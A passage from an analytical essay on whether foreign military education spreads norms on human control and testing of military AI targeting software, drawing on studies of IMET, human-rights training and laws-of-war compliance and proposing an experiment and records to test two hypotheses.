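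Iraqi Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki put political allies from his own Shia community in command of divisions, according to an article in War on the Rocks. *Why the Afghan and Iraqi Armies Collapsed* also discusses nepotism, politicisation and partner leaders whose aims differed from the coalition's. The War on the Rocks article describes Liberia's new army as now serving the rule of law, but its author helped build that army and so had a stake in its success.

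We can't tell from two countries how much the leaders mattered. Iraq was fighting a large insurgency for much of the period, while Liberia was at peace and had an army of fewer than 2,000. Still, the comparison points to the danger that a president who wants fast strikes could promote the commanders who deliver them, which a survey of soldiers would miss.

### Young officers and old generals in Turkey

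Another difficulty, seen in Turkey's history, is that soldiers can be loyal to more than one group. When American advisers began arriving in 1947, the Turkish army's senior officers admired the German military tradition. Güvenç and Uyar (2021), in *Lost in translation or transformation?*, report that the two militaries clashed from the start and that American aid did not remake Turkey's forces on American lines. *Turkish-American military cooperation and transformation of Turkish army* (2024), a doctoral dissertation, similarly concludes that by the mid-1960s the army was a better-equipped version of its old self.

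One quarrel was over whether an officer from a higher headquarters could inspect an officer who outranked him. The Americans wanted to allow it, but Turkish custom forbade it. A major who returns from an exchange with questions about a general's new software could meet the same objection.

The training did help to change who held power. Younger officers had gained standing because they knew American methods well. Güvenç and Uyar write that these officers removed the German-trained old guard after the 1960 coup. The purge ended the careers of about 7,200 officers, including 90 percent of generals and admirals, and colonels commanded some divisions for two years.

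Joyce's theory suggests that soldiers in a crisis will protect the army's unity. The young Turkish officers broke that unity, apparently because they felt closer to their own generation. It is unclear how much their American instructors had taught them about civilian control, so the case doesn't show that they had accepted it and then abandoned it. The recent survey of Turkish officers in *From Training to Influence* doesn't clarify this, because it concerns American influence. Still, anyone applying the theory has to ask which group an officer would be loyal to.

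### An order to cut approval times

An invented case applies the same logic to AI. The major has come home from staff college and now runs the cell that approves strikes for a brigade. Enemy crews are firing rockets at the brigade from lorries hidden in a town. The drone software, still untested over towns, recommends which lorries to hit. The cell normally spends five minutes on each recommendation and compares it with a second source. As casualties mount, the brigade commander orders the major to cut the time to thirty seconds.

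| Norm | What it asks of the major |
|---|---|
| Human control | Take enough time to judge each recommendation and reject the wrong ones |
| Testing | Don't rely on the software in a setting where nobody has tested it |
| Protection of civilians | Do everything feasible to check that a lorry is a military target |
| Obedience | Carry out a superior's lawful order |
| Loyalty | Stop the rockets before they kill more of the brigade |

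Speed has no row of its own because it matters here only as a way to save lives and follow the order.

The major is in a harder position in one respect than the Liberian army leaders in Joyce's story, who thought the president's order was plainly illegal. The major can't simply tell the commander that the order is unlawful, and may not be sure that it is, because a commander is normally entitled to decide how long a review takes. Thirty seconds might be enough for a launcher standing alone in a field, but it is probably too little for a lorry in a crowded street, where a hurried reviewer is also more exposed to automation bias.

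If Atkinson is right that a long exchange changes beliefs, the major is likely to object, or at least to keep the second source for lorries in the town. People who think exchanges mainly build contacts would expect the major to act like any other officer. If training adds capability without restraint, the major will obey and use skills from the course to make the faster process run smoothly. Grewal's argument implies that the major will do what the host's officers did. An officer who had watched American colonels demand more evidence would ask for it too, while one who had picked up the Pentagon's impatience with "blockers" would cut the time.

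Joyce's theory also predicts that, in a classroom, the major would defend human control more firmly than colleagues who never went abroad. But under rocket fire, the major would look for the choice that keeps the brigade together, which probably means obeying the commander.

Loyalty could also give the major a reason to check. Some of the lorries in the town may belong to the brigade's own supply column, and the Patriot crews in 2003 killed allied airmen because they trusted a machine. An instructor could appeal to this loyalty by presenting testing as a way to avoid killing one's own side. This argument would do less to protect civilian drivers, because the brigade has no such loyalty to them.

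### Teaching a ranking in advance

Joyce recommends that trainers say openly which norm comes first when two conflict. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, she gives the example "people first, governments second". In *Rethinking How the United States Trains Foreign Militaries* (2022), she writes that trainers rarely make this ranking clear, partly because policymakers may not want foreign soldiers to defy a friendly government. A Pentagon official told her that American advice on what to do when civilians give illegal orders amounts to "54 different answers".

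For AI, a course could teach a ranking specific enough to use under fire. Officers might learn that no one may strike on an untested system's recommendation alone, however urgent the situation, but that the commander may shorten any other step. They would then practise the rocket attack scenario with an instructor playing an angry commander. They would have to propose something the commander could accept, such as hitting only lorries seen firing on drone footage while the brigade moves its troops out of range.

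Evidence from Liberia gives some reason to doubt that taught norms hold under conflict. Interviews with instructors and a review of the teaching materials confirmed that the Americans had taught the ranking there, and senior Liberian officers said the training had prepared them to be "very bold" in refusing improper requests. But the soldiers' support for putting people first still fell when they heard the story. The instructors may not have made soldiers practise the choice, or a ranking learned in class may not survive a real conflict. The experiment can't tell us which explanation is right.

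A foreign course also cannot make its ranking of norms official in the major's own army. If that army punishes delay, the major will know that speed comes first there, whatever the instructor said.

### Sparing the officer the choice

One could reasonably reply that no army should leave such a decision to a major under fire. Written procedures could require a second source for every strike in an untested setting. Before the war, a legal adviser could decide which steps a commander may shorten. Engineers could block the software from recommending targets in any kind of terrain where it has not passed a test.

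Joyce argues that armies need doctrine and military courts, rather than more training of individuals, to uphold a norm when soldiers' support for it weakens. When President Trump suggested in 2018 that American soldiers might shoot at migrants who threw rocks, military leaders and analysts could appeal to established rules, and they quickly pointed out that this would be illegal. Liberia's army, by contrast, still had no working system of military justice in 2017.

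Rules of this kind would help the major a great deal, because "The standing order doesn't allow it" is much easier to say to a commander than "I think you are wrong" and doesn't sound disloyal. The rules also let people who are not under attack decide how to weigh civilian lives against speed.

But every safeguard needs someone to maintain it. A technical limit works only if the army knows where the software performs well, which again requires testing. Most armies would want a way to override the limit in an emergency, and a commander under rocket fire will consider the situation an emergency. The legal adviser may depend on the same commander for promotion. As Iraq shows, a political leader can also replace the people who apply the rules.

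If graduates write the standing order in peacetime, an exchange would need to give them a good understanding of human control, and they would need some patience to work through committees. That is easier to ask of an officer than defying a commander during an attack, and the order would also bind colleagues who never went abroad.

### An experiment on orders and speed

Researchers could test these ideas in a simulated exercise. Officers would review the drone software's recommendations for strikes in a town, knowing that nobody had tested the software there. Researchers would mainly measure whether each officer kept checking a second source, so the exercise would record what officers do as well as what they say.

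All the officers would first take the same lesson on human control and testing. A random half would also learn and practise the ranking, while the rest spent that time on another subject. Within each half, researchers would randomly assign some officers to do the exercise in calm conditions and the others to face a rocket attack and the order to cut approval times. Everyone would then answer identically worded questions, which would avoid the main problem with Joyce's measure of cohesion.

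Suppose 80 percent keep the check in calm conditions, with or without the ranking. Under attack, the share falls to 50 percent among officers without the ranking and 65 percent among those who learned it. The ranking would then have reduced the fall by 15 percentage points. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting this, each of the four groups would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 278

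The study would need 1,112 officers, about four times as many people as Joyce surveyed. A small army could not supply that many, so researchers would have to work in several countries. This would also show whether the Liberian result holds elsewhere.

Two more groups could do the exercise with a standing order that requires the second source, one in calm conditions and one under rocket attack. If both groups kept the check equally often, while officers who had only learned the ranking dropped it under attack, host states would do better to teach visitors how to write such orders. Another group could face the attack without the commander's order, to show whether officers drop the check because of the danger or because the commander told them to.

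## What human rights and laws-of-war training has changed in conduct

An officer who follows a norm in combat may still not change how the rest of the army behaves. Nobody has measured this for norms on AI. There is more evidence on older norms, because the United States has long taught foreign forces about human rights and the Red Cross has long taught soldiers the laws of war.

The human rights studies examine foreign training, but they compare whole countries and reveal little about what individual graduates did. The laws-of-war studies look more closely at soldiers and their units, but nearly all of them concern armies that train their own people.

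### Killings of civilians after American training

Omelicheva, Carter and Campbell (2017), in *Military Aid and Human Rights*, examined whether state forces killed fewer civilians after their country received American training. Their data, drawn from five international news sources, covered deliberate killings of civilians during wider conflicts. They counted killings by soldiers, police and other state agents, and some by people the state had only backed.

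They then compared these deaths with American spending and student numbers two years earlier, using official reports for 1995 to 2012. They controlled for each country's wealth, population, region, democracy and general human rights record. More than 92 percent of their observations, each covering one country in one year, had no such deaths.

| Programme | Where there was more money | Where there were more students |
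|---|---|---|
| IMET | Fewer deaths | Fewer deaths |
| Special forces exchanges | No clear link | Fewer deaths |
| Counterterrorism fellowships | More deaths | Fewer deaths |
| Foreign Military Financing, which helps countries buy American arms | More deaths | More deaths |
| All programmes together | Fewer deaths | More deaths |

Omelicheva and colleagues conclude that education and personal contact reduce killings, while arms sales that include some technical training do not. Higher total US military aid was associated with more deaths. Expected deaths were 6 percent higher when aid per head was about 2.7 times as high.

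Each additional IMET student was associated with about 1 percent fewer expected killings. Countries in the programme sent roughly 50 students a year on average, which would compound to a reduction of almost 40 percent (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Because the published 1 percent figure is rounded, the reduction could be anywhere from 22 to 53 percent.

Like the effect Atkinson measured, this one appears too soon for graduates to have caused it by rising to senior command. IMET numbers may partly reflect that a government was already trying to restrain its forces. The link with special forces exchanges also suggests this, because those exchanges are mainly meant to train Americans.

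Other results in the article are also hard to reconcile. Omelicheva and colleagues report in one place that IMET spending is significantly linked to fewer deaths, and in another they call its effect insignificant. When they replaced killings with an index that also covers torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, American assistance generally went with worse scores. They also checked whether the choice of countries could explain their results. They interpret most of these checks as showing that the programmes probably had no effect on the scale of killings, which would undercut their main conclusion.

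Atkinson, by contrast, found no clear effect on torture and killing. The two studies cover different years and count abuse differently, so both could be right. But a host could not tell from them with confidence whether its courses save lives.

Martinez Machain's *School of influence* examines whether human rights training makes security forces behave better. Using worldwide data and a newly coded sample from Latin America, she found an improvement only in very limited cases. Hosts often give this training because a force has been abusing people. If the worst forces receive the most training, comparing them with other forces can make the training look less useful than it is. With IMET, selection probably has the opposite effect and makes the training look more useful than it is.

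Studies of particular regions don't settle the question, because Joyce's results for Africa are the opposite of Martin and Romero's findings on the School of the Americas. An average across all foreign training would therefore hide large differences between programmes.

### What the auditors found

American agencies rarely kept the records that could have answered some of these questions. GAO found in 1990 that nobody had a system for evaluating IMET. GAO's *International Military Education and Training* (2011) described much the same gap.

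By June 2011 the Pentagon had updated career information on 978 of nearly 88,000 IMET graduates, or about 1 percent. Officials updated a graduate's record only when that person reached a prominent position, so anyone who used the database to study what graduates did with their training would have learned only about the most successful ones.

American training managers posted abroad often knew more about graduates' careers. Thirty-five of the 59 who answered a question about this kept some career information on all or most graduates, though they were required to report only on prominent ones. Others kept almost nothing, and one manager told GAO that once a student had returned from training, "I am done with him."

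GAO also reviewed course plans for 29 countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, ranked as "not free". Only 8 plans listed human rights as an objective, or 11 counting related aims such as better relations between soldiers and civilians. Seven of 12 managers in countries ranked "not free" or "partly free" said human rights were not a priority compared with other aims. If the courses were mainly meant to teach English or build up a navy, that would help explain why researchers struggle to find an effect on abuse.

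State Department and Pentagon officials acknowledged in GAO's *Security Assistance* (2019) that they had never assessed whether human rights training worked. They had surveyed IMET graduates from 2007 to 2014, but only about how much the graduates thought they had learned, not about what they or their armies did afterwards.

Officials also gave reasons the courses might have little effect. Planners typically added the human rights course after settling the rest of an aid package, which left instructors little chance to fit it to the unit or its equipment. The course usually took place in a classroom, but State Department officials thought soldiers would learn more by practising how to run a checkpoint properly than by looking at slides about treaties. Even well-taught soldiers might lack the equipment to strike precisely, or serve in an army whose courts did not punish violations.

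By 2021 GAO had marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. The Pentagon had a new system for tracking human rights training and a timeline for evaluations, and the State Department had a plan with indicators for IMET. These steps are useful, but an agency can complete them all without learning whether any army has become less abusive.

A later evaluation, the Department of Defense's *International Professional Military Education*, covered 2010 to 2020 and included one country each in Africa, the Indo-Pacific and Latin America. The evaluators concluded that courses build relationships, but that the Pentagon does not consistently maintain them. This fits the view that exchanges create contacts more than they change beliefs, though the evaluators asked about alliances and management, so they were unlikely to find a change in respect for human rights. They also reported that the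 Pentagon lacked consistent measures of what the courses achieve. More recently, the DoD Inspector General (2025) noted that officials had not completed performance evaluations for contractors who support the monitoring and evaluation of this kind of work.

Knowles and Matisek (2020), in *Is Human Rights Training Working with Foreign Militaries?*, argue that a bad evaluation may be worse than none. They suspect most programmes would pass such an evaluation, because officials would count hours of slides and the number of people attending. The European Union had trained more than 14,000 Malian personnel since 2013, yet Mali's forces still faced accusations of abuse and ethnic bias. Knowles and Matisek would instead record who attends a course, whether participants come from all the country's ethnic groups, and whether they treat each other better by the end.

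Their measures work better than a count of training hours for studying a divided army, but they still describe only classroom behaviour. To study later conduct, researchers need to know which units received training and what those units did afterwards. In 2002 Amnesty International USA's *Unmatched Power, Unmet Principles* reported that American special forces had given combat training to parts of the Rwandan army before the army committed widespread abuses, but which parts had been trained remained unclear. DSCA's 2026 instruction to record each student's unit should make it easier to identify trained units, at least for future courses.

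### Why soldiers obey the laws of war

For the Red Cross study *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004), researchers questioned about a hundred current and former fighters in each of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. They also reanalysed a survey of some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones.

People almost everywhere agreed that war should have limits. They agreed less on specific questions, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy. Fighters could know a rule and sincerely support it without being inclined to follow it. Some used their knowledge of the law to excuse what they had done.

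Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that changing what a soldier's superiors order, practise and punish matters more than persuading each soldier. In their view, abuses result more often from the lack of a clear order against them than from an order to commit them. They advised the Red Cross to teach law rather than morality, because soldiers can always find a moral excuse but have more trouble pretending that an illegal act is legal. Their evidence on conduct is indirect, however, because the surveys recorded what people said they would do.

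Fourteen years later, Terry and McQuinn's *The Roots of Restraint in War* kept most of this advice but rejected the part about morality. It drew on surveys and interviews that the political scientist Andrew Bell conducted with 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 of the Philippine army. In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise a commander on whether to strike a bomb-maker in a residential area, where the strike would probably kill civilians. Some heard that their unit's legal officer considered the strike unlawful, some heard that most of their unit thought it unethical, and some heard both.

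Officers' support for a hypothetical strike fell most when they heard about both the law and the values behind it. They also responded more than ordinary soldiers to either one alone. This is a good reason to teach the two together, although officers would find it much harder to refuse a real strike than to advise against a hypothetical one.

The two Red Cross studies and Bell's other work allow a rough comparison of ways to teach restraint.

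Bell's research in the two armies found that training worked best when it combined briefings, discussion, case studies and field exercises rather than relying on lectures alone. Soldiers in both armies valued instructors who had faced such choices in combat, and generally gave poor ratings to military lawyers who had not. Junior Filipino soldiers made an exception for civilian lawyers from the Red Cross.

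Drills can show people how they behave when they are tired. During a week-long exercise, Australia's Royal Military College deprived cadets of sleep and food while instructors tried to draw them into unlawful acts, and many went along. The cadets were shocked when the college later played them anonymised recordings, and said the experience had taught them more than any other about the need for firm principles. The college then added ethics training under stress to its programme, and Terry and McQuinn report that this made cadets significantly more likely to adopt norms of restraint.

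Orders and sanctions work best when they come from the soldier's own army. Australian and Philippine soldiers worried much more about punishment under national and military law than under international law itself. Armies also teach officers restraint through their promotion systems, as Ratner points out in describing Bell's research.

Peers influenced soldiers more than the threat of punishment did. Bell told soldiers that 25, 50 or 75 percent of their peers opposed a strike that would kill many civilians. Peer opposition moved soldiers towards restraint, but increases above 50 percent had progressively less effect. Peer influence can also protect bad habits. Australia held 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in its forces between 1971 and 2009, and new cases kept appearing.

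### Evidence from the battlefield

Surveys of soldiers leave open whether training changes what happens in war. The most direct evidence comes from Bell's work on American units in Iraq and Afghanistan, which found that units whose officers had received more intensive training in restraint used less violence against civilians, even after accounting for the officers' ability as combat leaders. *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (Bell 2024), a later summary of US Army surveys, again concluded that training in the laws of war, formally called international humanitarian law (IHL), can change both attitudes and behaviour in battle.

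This is stronger evidence than the comparisons between countries, because the units belonged to one army and fought in the same wars. But the officers were not randomly assigned to their training. People who choose a longer or stricter education may already be more careful, and an army may give them different missions.

Bell's *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* helps explain why the training may need to be intensive. He describes a "combatant's trilemma" between gaining a military advantage, protecting one's own troops and protecting civilians. Cadets seemed to need the most intensive training, such as four years at West Point, to put civilians ahead of their own troops. The major faces the same choice during the rocket attack.

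Even the 2018 study leaves much unknown about how long restraint lasts. Political Violence at a Glance's *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* raises this question and notes that the study did not fully control for other features of the armed groups and their conflicts. An officer who returns from abroad may go years before facing a situation that tests the norms.

The findings from Australia, the Philippines and the United States, which include the best results, are also hard to apply to exchanges. They come from armies that write their own soldiers' orders, decide on their promotions and can put them on trial. A foreign college can lecture and run drills, but it controls none of these things and has little influence over the visitor's comrades at home.

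The experiment on comrades suggests that a host might achieve more by teaching five officers from one headquarters than one officer from each of five. In a headquarters of 20 officers, one who has taken a course on AI makes up 5 percent of the group, while five make up 25 percent, the smallest share that Bell tested. Concentrating places in this way would go against the common practice of spreading them widely to make as many friends as possible, and nobody appears to have tried it for AI.

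### What happens when an army imports a rule

Soldiers usually won't follow a rule from abroad until it has been put into a local form. If they mainly fear their own army's courts, the treaty rules they are taught have to be written into a national law, a standing order or a checklist. Terry and McQuinn also found that the law carries more weight when teachers connect it with values that soldiers already hold.

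In early 2015, in response to reports of abuse by volunteer units fighting Islamic State, Iraq's most influential Shia cleric, Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, issued guidance listing acts that Islamic law forbids in war. Although the guidance was framed in religious terms, most of the list matches important parts of international law, including respect for civilians and for the dead. Fighters who would have ignored a Red Cross lawyer had reason to listen to Sistani, who had helped mobilise them. It is unclear how far the guidance changed their conduct. Terry and McQuinn's team found little sign of its influence on Twitter, but Twitter may be a poor guide to how the fighters behaved.

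Exchanges played no part in that case. The nearest documented case of returning officers changing written procedures comes from Fabian's interviews in Hungary, where senior IMET graduates said they had put what they learned into manuals and exercises. Because this rests on the graduates' own accounts, a researcher would have to confirm it by comparing the manuals before and after, establishing who drafted the changes, and checking whether units followed them. Hur, in *Strategic Alliances and Educational Empowerment*, interviewed security cooperation officers and civilian staff from Colombia, Ethiopia, Georgia and elsewhere about two American programmes. Similar interviews could reveal more cases if researchers also asked to see the documents.

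When an army adapts a foreign rule, it can also remove the part that restrains powerful people, as the Turkish quarrel over inspecting senior officers suggests. An army might copy a foreign manual on testing AI almost word for word but exempt any system that the chief of staff has declared urgent. The manual would look like evidence that the norm had spread, even though the army had never tested the chief of staff's preferred drone software over a town.

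Other changes could strengthen the norm. An army that buys all its AI abroad could turn a foreign manual's chapters on laboratories into ten questions for suppliers, and have a safety office that commanders already respect ask them. Researchers who looked only for the host's wording would miss such changes.

### How the norms on AI compare

Human control and testing differ from the older norms in ways that should affect how easily they spread.

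| | Human rights and laws of war | Testing of military AI | Human control of military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding treaties, often backed by national law | Mostly voluntary, though some states must review new weapons | Governments disagree about what existing law requires |
| Clarity of a violation | Clear for killing prisoners, less so for strikes that also harm civilians | Clear if nobody ran a test, unclear if the test was too easy | Unclear, because no text sets a minimum review |
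| Visibility to outsiders | Often high, through victims, witnesses and reporters | Low, because reports stay with the ministry and supplier | Very low, because a hurried approval looks like a careful one |
| Punishment | Military courts and loss of aid, where governments use them | A refused contract, or nothing | Usually nothing unless a strike breaks another law |
| Benefit to the force | Often indirect, such as keeping the support of civilians | Direct when a failure would endanger its own troops | Mixed, because a review catches errors but takes time |

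Because the AI norms have weak legal force, instructors cannot draw the legal line that Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard thought so useful. An instructor can tell a class that killing a prisoner is a crime in every army. The closest equivalent for testing is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. A lawyer can hardly do that for targeting software without some evidence of how it behaves, but the article does not set a testing standard, and the United States has not joined the protocol.

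An army could still provide much of the clarity itself by writing specific rules. "Nobody may use this software over a town until it has passed a trial there" is as easy to understand as a ban on shooting prisoners. A rule this clear is harder to write for human control, because a colonel who spends thirty seconds on a target may have judged it well or pressed a button without thinking.

Conduct that outsiders cannot easily see would be hard to study as well as to correct. Omelicheva and colleagues could count killings because journalists reported them, but newspapers don't list the tests that armies skipped. After a mistaken strike on a lorry, outsiders may learn that it was carrying bread but never find out that software had recommended the strike. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard warned that killing at a distance, or on a screen, makes it easier for soldiers to deny or play down the results. Terry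 and McQuinn add that autonomous weapons put more distance between people and the battlefield and can help governments dilute responsibility for what happens there.

Punishment is the easiest of these to copy from the older norms. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard urged commanders to act on minor offences before soldiers came to regard worse ones as normal. An army could likewise discipline soldiers who skip a software check, even when nobody is hurt. It would also need to punish any officer who ordered them to skip it.

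Whichever of the two norms benefits the force more may spread further. Soldiers have some selfish reasons to spare civilians. Terry and McQuinn cite research on Afghanistan which found that harm caused by the international force increased support for the Taliban, while harm caused by the Taliban did not increase support for the international force. But this backlash reaches a unit slowly and often falls on the troops who replace it, whereas a drone that crashes or a missile that hits a friendly aircraft hurts the army at once.

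### Two hypotheses, and the records that could test them

The first hypothesis is that norms on testing will spread more easily than norms on human control, because unreliable weapons endanger the people who use them. An officer returning from an exchange can present testing as a way to protect soldiers and avoid wasting money, which may persuade even a commander with no interest in foreign norms.

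Like an appeal to loyalty, though, this argument does less to protect civilians. If testing spreads through self-interest, armies will probably test first whether their systems crash, resist jamming and avoid their own troops, and only later whether they can recognise civilians. An army could have an excellent testing programme that never checks whether its systems recognise civilian vehicles, such as delivery lorries.

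The second hypothesis is that **human control will spread less easily where it slows action**. Staff who choose targets for the following day have time to check a second source, and may welcome a rule that requires it. Delay is much more dangerous for a crew facing incoming rockets. Armies may therefore accept human control readily in planning but cut it back in fast combat.

Neither hypothesis has been tested. A trial like the one proposed earlier could show what officers learn, but only an army's own records can show whether its conduct changes. Three kinds of records would be especially useful.

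- **Doctrine**, including standing orders, would show what the army tells its people to do. The second hypothesis would gain support if an army required a careful review for planned strikes but allowed commanders to shorten it during an attack. If graduates' armies kept the same review in both situations, and the software's logs showed that officers followed it, the hypothesis would be wrong.
- **Procurement rules** and contracts would show whether the army can insist on a trial. Under the first hypothesis, requirements for local tests should appear sooner and in more countries than requirements for human review. If the two appeared together, or control came first, testing would have no special advantage.
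- **Test reports** would show whether the army used its rules. If requirements multiplied but few reports followed, testing would have spread only on paper. The reports would also reveal whether engineers had looked for harm to civilians or only for danger to their own side.

Researchers would also need dates to link any change to an exchange. A new rule that appears after a graduate takes charge of procurement is stronger evidence of the exchange's influence than one that was already in draft. Researchers should also compare armies that bought the same systems but sent nobody on the course, because a supplier or an alliance may have required the same tests of all of them.

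Some of this evidence is public, since many defence ministries publish tenders and at least some of their purchasing rules. Test reports and software logs are usually secret, but national auditors, such as the GAO in the United States, can sometimes see them and publish a summary. Auditors may therefore be better placed than academics to find out whether the major's army tested its drones over a town before using them in one.
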